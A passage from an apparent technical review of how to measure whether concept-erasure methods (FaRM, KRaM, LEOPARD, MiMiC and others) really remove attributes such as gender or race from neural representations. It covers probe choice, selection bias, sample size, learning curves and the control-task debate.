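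Akbari and colleagues compared their original probes with deeper networks and random forests. The comparison favours the original probes, which had ten attempts while each alternative had three, but it still shows that adding depth is no substitute for trying a different kind of probe.

### No single probe is always strongest

Simai and colleagues chose a five-layer network for their main results because it was the strongest in a search over probes. For each erased representation, they trained the network three times from different starting weights and kept the highest accuracy. They then tested their method against three other kinds of probe.

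| Probe | Bias in Bios, gender | DIAL-MENTION, race | DIAL-SENTIMENT, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network, three restarts | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine, seven settings | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, two settings | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| Chance level | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

The nearest-neighbour probe gives each new vector the most common label among the training vectors closest to it. It has no weights to train, so it cannot stop too early or get stuck. With only two settings, it recovered the most about gender in the biographies and about race in DIAL-MENTION. In DIAL-SENTIMENT it scored below chance, and the network did best.

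The choice of probe affects how much leakage an evaluator finds on DIAL-MENTION. The network beat chance by 2.8 points, while nearest neighbours beat it by 7.2, so an evaluator using only the network would have missed about 60% of the leakage that nearest neighbours detected. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers had at least 100,000 held-out examples, since they drew 20 non-overlapping samples of 5,000 for a separate test of independence. If the probes were tested on those examples, the standard error is below 0.2 points.

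Even 57.3% accuracy may understate how much of the concept remains. A probe that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour also copies any noise in that label. By a standard result in learning theory, if such a probe scores 57.3% with two classes and unlimited data, the best possible probe could score anywhere from 57.3% to about 69%. Simai and colleagues do not say how many neighbours they used, and averaging over more would narrow this range.

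They conclude that their main findings do not depend on the type of probe. That is reasonable for the biographies and DIAL-SENTIMENT, where all the probes were within about three points of chance. For DIAL-MENTION, it is true of the claim that little information about race remains, but not of the claim that none remains.

The best probe also differed between the two papers. On the one-round encoder's vectors, the support vector machine beat the networks by more than 25 points. On the biographies that Simai and colleagues erased, the four-layer network beat the support vector machine by 1.3 points. An evaluator can't know beforehand which probe will work best on a new erasure method, so it isn't safe to rely only on the one that won an earlier comparison.

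### Undoing a known transformation

In another experiment, Simai and colleagues changed only the arrangement of the vectors. They took internal vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba language model, for prompts labeled toxic or non-toxic. A new probe predicted toxicity from the unmodified vectors with 86.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. They then applied MiMiC, a method that steers a model by shifting and stretching one group's vectors so that their average and spread match those of the other group.

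After MiMiC, a new probe scored 71.3%, so by that measure the method had removed 42% of the accuracy above chance. But anyone who knows the shift and stretch can reverse them. When the researchers did this and trained another probe, it scored 84.9%, so only about 5% of the above-chance accuracy was missing.

Like standard scaling, the reverse operation adds no information if it is the same for every vector, so the first probe missed at least 13.6 points. A neural probe could in principle learn the reverse operation in its first layer, which also shifts and stretches its input, so the problem was probably the training, not the probe family. Unlike standard scaling, though, the reverse operation requires the evaluator to know how the eraser worked.

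### FaRM, KRaM and LEOPARD under different probes

Three recent methods show how hard it is to compare leakage figures between papers. FaRM (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) trains a network to spread out the vectors within each group until the groups become hard to distinguish. KRaM (2023) is a kernel version of the same idea. LEOPARD, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), projects the vectors onto a chosen number of directions, picked to make the groups' distributions match as closely as possible. Its "cascaded" version applies a form of LEACE first.

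Saillenfest and Lemberger measured all three with neural probes from scikit-learn and averaged the accuracy over five runs.

| Data and attribute | FaRM | KRaM | Cascaded LEOPARD | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, gender (two classes) | 52.7% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 50% |
| Bias in Bios, gender | 58.8% | 56.4% | 54.1% | 53.5% |
| DIAL, race | 53.7% | 53.7% | 57.2% | 50% |

The LEOPARD column contains the first published figures for that method. The figures in the FaRM and KRaM columns come from Saillenfest and Lemberger's own reimplementations, not from the methods' inventors.

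The closest comparison with a later test is on the biographies, where both papers used the final-layer vector of the same frozen BERT model and followed the copy of the dataset from *Null It Out*. In the 2025 figures, FaRM was 5.3 points above chance and KRaM was 2.9. Akbari and colleagues found that even the best earlier method stayed 8 points above chance, so both FaRM and KRaM must have leaked at least that much, which for KRaM is nearly three times the earlier figure.

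One paper reports an average and the other a maximum, but this explains only a small part of the difference. The spread between runs in the 2025 figures is 0.2 points for FaRM and 0.3 for KRaM. If the ten later probes had differed only by chance variation of that size, the highest would have exceeded the average by about half a point at most. The support vector machines may account for much of the rest. However, FaRM and KRaM were trained separately for each paper, and each paper was promoting a competing method, so one copy may have erased less than the other.

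For fine-tuned vectors, Akbari and colleagues used FaRM's original training and test split of the biographies. The best earlier method was 14 points above chance. That result can't be compared with the 58.8% either, because fine-tuning changes the vectors.

The DIAL figures are even less comparable. Saillenfest and Lemberger used equal numbers of tweets from each group and took their vectors from DeepMoji, an emoji-prediction model further trained on sentiment. Akbari and colleagues compared the methods on BERT vectors, and 63.1% of their DIAL-SENTIMENT examples belonged to one group. A rise from 3.7 points above chance to 9 or 13 could come from the probe, the language model or the data.

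There is no figure yet from a stronger probe to compare with LEOPARD's original 54.1%. Simai and colleagues include LEOPARD in their comparison but show its results only as points in a plot. They write that the other methods, apart from Obliviator, either leaked considerably more gender information than theirs or lost much more accuracy on professions.

Changing the measure can also reverse the ranking of erasure methods. Besides the probe's accuracy, Saillenfest and Lemberger report how many bits it takes to transmit the attribute labels with the probe's help. More bits should mean better erasure. On the biographies, FaRM ranks best of the three methods by bits (about 237,000) but worst by probe accuracy (58.8%). Cascaded LEOPARD had the lowest probe accuracy but only about 194,000 bits.

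The DIAL dataset has 176,000 tweets, so anyone could write down every race label in 176,000 bits without a probe. The reported bit counts after erasure are higher, between 309,000 and 336,000. A probe can only do worse than no probe if it is often confident and wrong, which usually means that it has overfitted. The bit counts therefore partly measure how badly the probe's probabilities were tuned, and a better-regularised probe might have ranked the erasure methods differently.

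Saillenfest and Lemberger also object to FaRM and KRaM on grounds that do not depend on any measurement. Both methods learn functions that are reversible in principle and become nearly irreversible only through training. LEOPARD deletes directions outright, so some information is certainly lost, but gender can remain in the directions it keeps. The evidence that it does not is again that a probe fails to find it.

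### How many settings to try

Suppose that an attribute remains and that one in ten of the settings an evaluator might choose would let the probe find it. If the evaluator draws n settings at random, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9^n.

If each randomly chosen probe setting has a 10% chance of detecting an attribute that is still present, an evaluator who tries five settings will miss it 59% of the time. Reaching a 90% chance of detecting it takes 22 settings.

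| Share of settings that work | Success with 5 draws | Success with 10 draws | Success with 22 draws | Draws needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 94% | 99.8% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 90% | 22 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 68% | 45 |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 230 |

Nobody knows in advance what share of probe settings will detect a remaining signal. An evaluator can estimate it by running the same search on data with a planted signal of the relevant size and counting how many settings detect it. If only two out of 40 do, testing five settings on the erased vectors would not be nearly enough.

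The formula assumes that every draw is an independent choice from a range that contains some working settings. Restarting a network from new weights does not count as a new draw if its learning rate or penalty is the problem. The three restarts in each of the recent papers protect against an unlucky start, but they test only one setting. More draws don't help if the range contains no working settings, as in the earlier example where C had to exceed about 120.

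Neighbouring settings also tend to succeed or fail together. Akbari and colleagues' seven combinations include only four values of γ (0.5, 1, 5 and 10), so if γ alone determines whether the machine finds the signal, they made only four attempts. Any regular grid repeats values in this way. A grid of five learning rates and five penalties takes 25 training runs but covers only five learning rates, whereas 25 random draws would cover 25.

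### Picking the best probe can create leakage

Reporting only the best of many probes can make an erased attribute look detectable, because some probes will beat chance by luck. Suppose the attribute is gone, the classes are balanced and the test set has 2,000 examples. A single probe's accuracy then has a standard error of 1.12 percentage points. The best of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best probe scores about 51.7%, compared with 50% for chance.

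| Test examples | Best of 3 probes | Best of 10 probes | Best of 100 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.9 points | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 98,344 | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

The last row uses the size of the biography test set in *Null It Out*. Probes trained on the same vectors often make the same mistakes, so the real excess is usually smaller than in the table. If every probe always guesses the larger class, there is no excess.

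The usual test for significance fails for the same reason. With 2,000 test examples, a single useless probe scores above 51.8% about 5% of the time, but the best of ten does so 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, of the time. To bring the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5%, the evaluator would have to raise the threshold to roughly 52.9%.

A separate validation set avoids the problem:

1. Train all the candidate probes on the training examples.
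2. Measure their accuracy on the validation examples and choose the best.
3. Measure the chosen probe once on the test examples, which have played no part in the choice.

If no probe can predict the attribute, the chosen probe scores 50% on average in the last step, however many candidates there were. But the validation set has to be large enough for the evaluator to recognise a good probe. Suppose nine candidates are useless and one can predict the attribute with 55% accuracy. The evaluator picks the right one about 99% of the time with 2,000 validation examples, but only about 48% of the time with 200. With the smaller set, the evaluator would often report that the attribute could not be found, even though one of the candidates could predict it.

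Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy among their ten probes and do not describe a separate validation step for choosing one. This hardly matters for the frozen biographies. With the data split they took from *Null It Out*, luck could add about 0.2 points to the best probe's accuracy, and the earlier methods left accuracy at least 8 points above chance. On a small dataset such as German, which covers 1,000 bank customers, the same procedure could create several points of apparent leakage.

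Selection can also lower the reported leakage. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration of their encoder with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best trade-off, scored as main-task accuracy minus leakage. If accuracy and leakage vary independently between seeds, each with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five seeds has on average 0.8 points less leakage and 0.8 points more main-task accuracy than a typical seed. Their probe's three restarts raise the measured leakage, but the two effects need not cancel, because the first depends on variation between encoders and the second on variation between probes.

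They say they treated every method this way, following the protocol of the Obliviator paper, so the ranking of the methods may still be fair. But the leakage they report comes from a lucky encoder, and someone who trains the method once should expect more leakage. The Obliviator paper's appendix describes the opposite choice. Akbari and colleagues say there that they ran Obliviator three times and reported the lowest trade-off curve, although their main text mentions five runs.

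## How much data does a probe need?

A probe from the right family, with well-chosen settings, can still score near chance if it has too few training examples. This shortfall is called estimation error, and it can be large even for a very simple classifier.

### Why a small sample pushes accuracy towards chance

Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed vectors with d coordinates. Within each class, the coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the two class averages are a distance Δ apart. The best possible probe has a flat boundary halfway between the averages. Its accuracy is Φ(Δ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For Δ = 1, the accuracy is 69.1%.

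A real probe has to estimate the averages. The mean-difference classifier averages n training examples, half from each class, and assigns a new vector to the class whose estimated average is closer. Its accuracy follows in four steps:

1. An average of n/2 examples has an error variance of 2/n in each coordinate, so the difference between the two averages has an error variance of 4/n.
2. Over all d coordinates, the squared length of the estimated difference is about Δ² + 4d/n. The Δ² comes from the real difference and the 4d/n from sampling noise.
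3. The classifier uses only a vector's position along this estimated difference. In that direction, each true class average lies about Δ²/(2√(Δ² + 4d/n)) from the boundary.
4. New vectors scatter around their class average with a standard deviation of 1, so the share that falls on the correct side is

Φ(Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4d/n))).

This leaves out small errors in the position of the boundary. *Asymptotic Properties of the Misclassification Errors for Euclidean Distance Discriminant Rule* (2014) also uses an approximation for this kind of classifier, because an exact formula is too hard to derive.

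The standard version of BERT produces vectors with 768 numbers. With 200 training examples and Δ = 1, the estimated difference in each coordinate is off by about 0.14. Over 768 coordinates, these errors combine into a vector of length 3.9, while the real difference has length 1. The classifier's direction is therefore mostly noise, and the class averages are only 0.25 apart along it.

| Distance Δ | 200 examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Best possible |
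|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.5% | 77.4% | 83.2% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 54.9% | 59.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 56.6% | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| 0.25 | 50.3% | 50.7% | 52.0% | 54.1% | 55.0% |

*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) proves a more extreme version. With enough uninformative coordinates, errors in the estimated averages can make almost any linear classifier perform no better than guessing, even when a perfect boundary exists.

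Real vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so the table gives only orders of magnitude. Many linear probes also do worse than it suggests. In the earlier example with 300 vectors and 270 coordinates, the formula matches the heavily penalised probe's result, but the unpenalised probe did about 18 points worse.

### Weaker signals need more data

Suppose erasure reduces the distance between the average vectors for men and women from 2 to 0.5. An evaluator who trains a probe on 1,000 examples sees its accuracy fall from 77.4% to 52.7%, which suggests that erasure removed 90% of the above-chance accuracy. The best possible probe falls from 84.1% to 59.9%, losing only 71% of its above-chance accuracy. The evaluator used the same probe and the same amount of data both times, but 1,000 examples were nearly enough for the original signal and far too few for the weaker one that remained.

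By the formula, a probe needs 4d/(3Δ²) examples to reach roughly half of the available above-chance accuracy. With 768 coordinates, that is 256 examples for a distance of 2, 4,096 for 0.5 and 16,384 for 0.25. Halving the distance quadruples the number of examples needed to reach the same share of the available accuracy. Reaching the same absolute accuracy takes about 16 times as many when sampling noise dominates, if the weaker signal allows that accuracy at all. A probe that succeeds on the original vectors may therefore have too little data to succeed on the erased ones.

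Sample size is hardly a problem for a linear probe on the full set of biographies. With the 295,079 biographies outside the test split of *Null It Out*, the formula gives 54.6% accuracy for a distance of 0.25, close to the best possible 55.0%. Sample size matters more for nonlinear signals, because a vector with 768 numbers has 295,296 squares and pairwise products, about one for each of those biographies. If the formula applied to these derived features, a probe would reach only 58.8% accuracy on a signal that allows 69.1%. This estimate is rough because the products are not normally distributed, but an attribute that remains only in such combinations clearly takes far more data to detect than one that lies along a single direction.

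One remedy is to give the probe fewer coordinates. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates this with 100 examples and 1,000 features, of which only the first ten differ between the classes. Adding uninformative features makes the classes harder to separate, so the paper recommends selecting a subset of them all. Choosing that subset is hard after erasure, because the erasure method has usually removed the directions an evaluator would pick first.

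### Training examples and test examples

A small training set lowers a probe's expected accuracy, and enlarging the test set only makes the estimate of that lower accuracy more precise. If the test set is small, the measured accuracy is noisy. With Δ = 1, a probe trained on 100,000 examples and tested on 200 scores 68.9% on average, but the standard error is 3.3 points, so a single result could easily be 64% or 74%.

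If both sets have 200 examples, the evaluator would need a probe score of about 55.8% to reject chance performance at the usual 5% significance level, and would miss this 19-point leak roughly 60% of the time.

Cross-validation makes better use of a fixed number of labeled examples than a single split does. With 1,000 examples, training on half and testing on the rest gives an expected accuracy of 57.4%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. In five-fold cross-validation, the evaluator trains five probes, each on 800 examples, and tests each on the remaining 200. Expected accuracy rises to 59.0%, and the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, or slightly more because the probes share training data.

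### What experiments found

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) changed only the amount of data available to the probe. They trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from the internal vectors of LSTM networks. One network had learned to predict words from 63 million sentences, while another had random, untrained weights. The last column shows the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent tag, without using any vectors.

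| Share of the labelled sentences | Trained network | Untrained network | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 96.0% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |

In the first layer, the untrained network's vectors look worse than a simple lookup table when the probe is trained on 1% of the labels, but they beat the table by nearly four points when it is trained on all of them. The vectors were the same in both cases, so a probe trained on a small sample can miss information that it could use with a larger one. The trained network's first layer lost only about two points when the labels were cut to 1%, so its results could not have shown how much data the untrained network required.

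Sample size can even reverse the ranking of representations. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, compared three representations of handwritten digits. With 60 training examples, the best was from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. Its probe had a log loss of 0.70, compared with 0.88 for features from a network trained on photographs and 1.54 for the raw pixels. With 31,936 examples, the photograph features had the lowest loss at 0.05, followed by the pixels at 0.10 and the autoencoder at 0.13. If the three representations had come from different erasure methods, the autoencoder's would have appeared to leak the most on the small sample and the least on the large one.

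Whitney and colleagues therefore propose fixing a target loss and reporting how many examples a probe needs to reach it. For a target of 0.1, an evaluation with only 60 examples would report "more than 60" for all three representations. With the larger set, the probe needs 3,395 examples for the photograph features, 31,936 for the pixels and more than 31,936 for the autoencoder. An erasure evaluation could report a failed probe in the same way, to make clear that the failure applies only up to the sample size tried.

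More recent work has measured these requirements in large language models. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels. One task was to tell true statements from false ones that differ only in the answer, such as the branch of the military in which somebody served. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. In seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.5 towards a floor. The share of that distance covered with D labels was close to

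D / (D + D₀).

D₀, the number of labels that covers half the distance, was 8,200 for the smallest model and 240 for the largest. On the fitted curve, a probe trained with 1,000 labels on the smallest model would reach an AUROC of only about 0.535, while one trained with a million labels reached about 0.82. Nobody had tried to erase anything from these models, but the 34-fold range in D₀ shows that a sample size that works for one set of representations can be far too small for another, even for the same attribute.

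Wu and Wei tried two probes, one that reads a single layer at the last word and a larger one that reads every layer at every word. The larger probe needed more labels. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it beat the simpler probe only with more than about 9,100 labels. With fewer labels, an evaluator who replaces a weak probe with a larger one can find less leakage.

This may have happened in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), which tests an erasure method for transmitted images. The researchers retested their trained models with a wider and deeper probe, trained for ten times as many epochs at four learning rates. On celebrity photographs, measured leakage from their method fell from 0.552 to 0.535. On another set of faces, the new probe scored between 0.153 and 0.160 for all four methods, below the paper's stated floor of 0.189. The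 researchers attribute part of this decrease to overfitting, since they chose the learning rate by accuracy on the probe's own training data. Better tuning might therefore have helped as much as more examples.

The variety of the examples matters too. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 artificial conversations. A typical probe reached half of its eventual improvement with 22 examples when detecting high-stakes situations, but needed 164 when detecting whether a reply followed the user's instruction. When the training examples were all of the same kind as the test examples, these numbers fell to about 7 and 11. Detecting instruction failures took more examples mainly because examples of one kind of failure did little to help the probe detect the others. The same may be true of an erased attribute.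 If gender shows up differently in the biographies of nurses and lawyers, a probe needs enough examples from both professions, so the total number of biographies can be misleading.

### Estimating the sample size in advance

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, offer a way to plan an experiment that compares two probe results, for example on two language models. The researcher runs a small pilot study and notes the difference in accuracy. A bound from learning theory then limits how far a fitted probe is likely to fall short of the best one in its family:

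√(2 · log(2|F|/δ) / n),

where |F| is the number of functions in the family and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Setting this equal to half the pilot difference and solving for n gives the recommended number of training examples.

They tested the recommendations by checking whether the comparison had at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (a power of 0.8). For BERT and a copy they damaged by training it on scrambled text, the recommendations ranged from about 17,000 to 50,000 examples, but in practice 1,024 training examples and 256 test examples were enough. For BERT and the older GloVe word vectors, whose accuracies were closer together, the recommendations ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million, depending on the pilot, but 16,384 training examples and 4,096 test examples were enough.

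The recommendations are more than large enough in these cases, but the theorem does not guarantee them. Zhu and colleagues let each weight of the probe take 2³² values and count 2³² × 769 possible probes for a vector of 768 numbers. If the weights can vary independently, the correct count is (2³²)⁷⁶⁹. With that count, one of the recommendations for the damaged BERT rises from about 22,000 to 7.9 million, too many to be useful. The published figures are better understood as rules of thumb that worked in a few experiments.

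Experiments with added noise support the idea that smaller differences generally require more data to detect. Distinguishing GloVe vectors from copies with added noise of variance 0.1 required 1,024 test examples. When the variance was 0.03, it required up to 16,384.

Their advice for very small pilot differences doesn't apply to erasure. They suggest that the two results may be the same, in which case more data would not help. But in the table above, a signal that allows 59.9% accuracy yields only 51.3% with 200 examples. An evaluator who stopped after that pilot would have wrongly concluded that erasure had succeeded, because the sample was too small.

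### How to read a learning curve

A learning curve plots a probe's accuracy on held-out data against the number of training examples. An evaluator can make one by training the probe on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, with several random samples at each size. The penalty and other settings need tuning at each size, because the best choice for 500 examples may work poorly for 4,000.

If the vectors contain no information about the attribute and the two classes are balanced, expected accuracy is 50% at every training set size. A rise in accuracy that exceeds sampling noise is evidence of leakage, even if the highest point is only 52%. If accuracy is still rising at the largest size, more data would probably reveal more leakage, and the last measurement is only a lower limit on the leakage.

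For the mean-difference classifier, an evaluator can in principle extend the curve to estimate where accuracy will level out, but in practice small measurement errors ruin the estimate. If z is the number for which Φ(z) equals the accuracy, then 1/z² = 4/Δ² + 16d/(Δ⁴n), which is a straight line when plotted against 1/n. Suppose an evaluator correctly measures an accuracy of 54.9% with 200 training examples, and then tests a probe trained on 1,000 examples on 1,000 test cases. The line gives a final accuracy of 61% instead of 69% if the second result is one standard error too low, and no limit below 100% if it is one standard error too high. Other probes follow other curves, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) concludes from a review of the literature that no single model fits them all.

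A flat learning curve is weaker evidence of erasure than it looks, partly because learning curves rise slowly. In the example with Δ = 1, accuracy rises by 1.8 points between 600 and 1,000 training examples, and it still has more than nine points to gain. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the curve could easily appear to have levelled off. Checkervarty counts a curve as saturated when no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 to AUROC, and puts the standard error of such a gain at 0.005 to 0.01. The apparent saturation point can therefore shift by a whole doubling.

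The choice of measure can also make a curve look flat. *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026) trained an attacker to reconstruct text vectors from versions with added noise. The attacker was nearly as accurate with about 60% of the training data as with all of it, but the paper observes that the estimated share of privacy violations can still increase slightly with more data. The full training set is less than twice the size of the 60% subset, so we can't infer much from either result about an attacker with ten times as many examples.

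A probe's accuracy can stay flat as training examples are added and then jump. Whitney and colleagues describe vectors of zeros and ones in which the label depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. A probe that treats each training example as an equation can solve for those positions once it has as many independent examples as coordinates. With 768 coordinates, its accuracy would be about 50% with 750 examples and almost exactly 100% with 790, so a curve that ended at 750 examples would show no sign of the jump.

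Poor settings can produce the same shape. In the earlier example of a feature of ±0.001, default logistic regression would stay at exactly 63.1% until it had about 1.2 million training examples, because the data would not outweigh the penalty before then.

A probe's accuracy can even fall as examples are added. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) calls this peaking, because the error rises to a peak before it declines, and notes that it can happen even when the probe family contains the best function. An unpenalised least-squares probe that picks the smallest weights when several solutions fit would show this on the earlier vectors with 270 coordinates and Δ = 2. By standard approximations, it would score about 66% with 100 examples, 55% with 260, 59% with 300 and 73% with 600. An evaluator who stopped at 260 might conclude that the higher score with 100 had been luck.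 *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) reports that most learning curves are better behaved, so a fall is a reason to check the penalty and collect more data.

### The claim that adversarial training needs little data

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, report that small datasets are enough to train an adversary. They used the Adult data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with gender as the attribute to hide. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units. They trained the main classifier on the full training set, but trained the adversary on the gender of only 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 people. Training the adversary on even 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, had a clear effect.

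However, the researchers measured the fairness of the income predictions. One measure was the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income, which was 19 percentage points without an adversary. The others were the same difference among people with the same actual income level. The researchers did not train a new probe to recover gender from the hidden layer. A network can make its predictions more equal by giving less weight to the units that encode gender, and a probe could still recover gender from those units. The experiment therefore shows that a little attribute data can change a classifier's decisions, but not that it is enough to remove the attribute.

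Data from 500 people is also probably not enough. The adversary trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 32, so it saw each person about 6,400 times. It could have memorised them, and the encoder could have reduced the adversary's accuracy by changing how it represented those 500 people in particular.

Scarce labels also weaken the test. If gender labels exist for only 500 people, an evaluator can train a probe on at most 500 examples. For a layer of 128 numbers and a remaining distance of 0.5, the formula then gives an expected accuracy of 54.4%, compared with 59.9% for the best possible probe. Testing the probe requires separate labels, and setting aside some of the 500 for this would lower the expected accuracy further.

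## Does a stronger probe find leftover information or create its own?

Larger probes, better settings and more labels can all raise the leakage an evaluator measures. Some researchers object that the extra accuracy may come from the probe rather than the representation, or that the leakage is real but doesn't matter.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

The first worry comes from research that uses probes to find out what a language model has learned about grammar, such as parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask whether a successful probe shows that the vectors encode grammar or only that the probe has learned grammar from its training labels.

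Hewitt and Liang address this question by training the same probe on a control task with random labels. Each word in the vocabulary is randomly given one of 45 tags and keeps it in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged 17. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They tested vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs.

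| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest that the network's small advantage on the real task may come from its own capacity, and recommend selective probes. They made probes more selective by shrinking the hidden layer, reducing the number of training sentences or penalising large weights. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents selectivity as the check for this problem.

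An evaluator of erasure who followed this advice would weaken the probe in exactly the ways that make it miss a remaining signal.

The control task also doesn't show that a probe can succeed without information from the vectors. The probe scores well on new sentences because the same words recur in them. It has to identify each word from its vector, then apply the tag it learned for that word from the training labels. Gender leaks in the same way when a probe detects the word "waitress" in a biography's vector and has learned from its labels that waitresses are women.

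*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar doubt about control tasks. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on randomly assigned tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure. The paper's other experiments suggested the opposite, so it questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone.

Memorising random labels doesn't help a probe if the labels are assigned to whole examples instead of recurring words. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on shuffled labels for entire sequences. On a parity task, these probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%. Random gender labels would also leave any probe at chance on new people in a dataset with one biography per person.

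### Why a probe cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. They rely on the data-processing inequality, which holds that no calculation on a vector can increase the information it contains about something else. For a trained probe f, a representation X and an attribute Z,

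I(Z; f(X)) ≤ I(Z; X).

The probe learns from the training labels how vectors relate to gender in general. The labels contain nothing about a new person's gender, so that information can only come from that person's vector.

The same reasoning gives a direct proof that accuracy above chance implies leakage. If X and Z are independent, the probability that a trained probe is right about a new person is

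P(f(X) = Z) = Σ P(f(X) = z) · P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over the classes z. This is a weighted average of the class frequencies, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is chance level. The number of layers in f makes no difference.

The proof assumes that the people in the test set are new, that the probe receives only their vectors, and that the evaluator has not used the test data to pick the best of several probes.

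Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, but their own results show that even this may not be enough. For each of eleven languages, they trained 50 networks of varying size to predict a word's part of speech from its BERT vector, and kept the one with the lowest log loss on validation data. They did the same for fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. If a BERT vector identifies the word, it should contain at least as much information about part of speech as the fastText vector does. Yet in six languages the BERT probe did slightly worse. In Turkish, its log loss was 0.36 bits, compared with 0.23 for fastText. If the true loss for BERT is at most 0.23 bits, the best of 50 networks missed at least 0.13 bits of the information in the BERT vectors, apart from sampling noise.

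### Leakage that belongs to one dataset

A probe may also pick up patterns that exist only in the data at hand. Suppose that 40 of the authors in a dataset write about football. Even if men and women are equally likely to do so, there is about a one in four chance that at least 24 of the 40 are the same gender. A probe can use this chance imbalance to predict gender. If a random split puts tweets by the same authors in both the training and test sets, the pattern will also seem to hold in the test set.

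Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, checked whether this explained the leakage that Elazar and Goldberg had found, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the experiment in which a network predicts whether a tweet mentions another user, with gender or age, but not race, as the attribute to hide. This time they set aside 10,000 test tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They then tested the probes trained on the original tweets, without retraining, on text from other sources. All the test sets were balanced, so guessing scores 50%.

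| Test data | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection, new authors | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| Tweets by 100 newly labelled authors | 50.9% | 52.6% | | |
| Tweets from another collection | 51.6% | 50.7% | | |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

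The probes stayed above chance on new authors from the original collection but mostly fell to around 50% accuracy elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage consists of spurious correlations in a small sample and would not bias the network's decisions about new text.

This result weakens the original study's practical warning. Elazar and Goldberg used tweets from the same collection to check for overfitting, so they could not tell whether a probe would work on other people's writing. Barrett and colleagues' experiment suggests that it usually would not.

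But the experiment doesn't show that adversarial training removed gender or age, because the probes also failed on networks trained without an adversary. In those networks, accuracy for age fell from 67.9% to around 51% on new sources, so the probes' failure after adversarial training can't show whether erasure worked.

The vectors of the new texts may also contain gender in a form that the old probe can't use. Barrett and colleagues note that the word "bling" might be associated with one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. A probe trained on the accessory reviews would then fail on the film reviews, although a new probe trained on the film reviews might succeed. They did not train new probes on the blogs or the hotel reviews, so their results show that the old probes' rules don't transfer but leave open whether those vectors contain gender.

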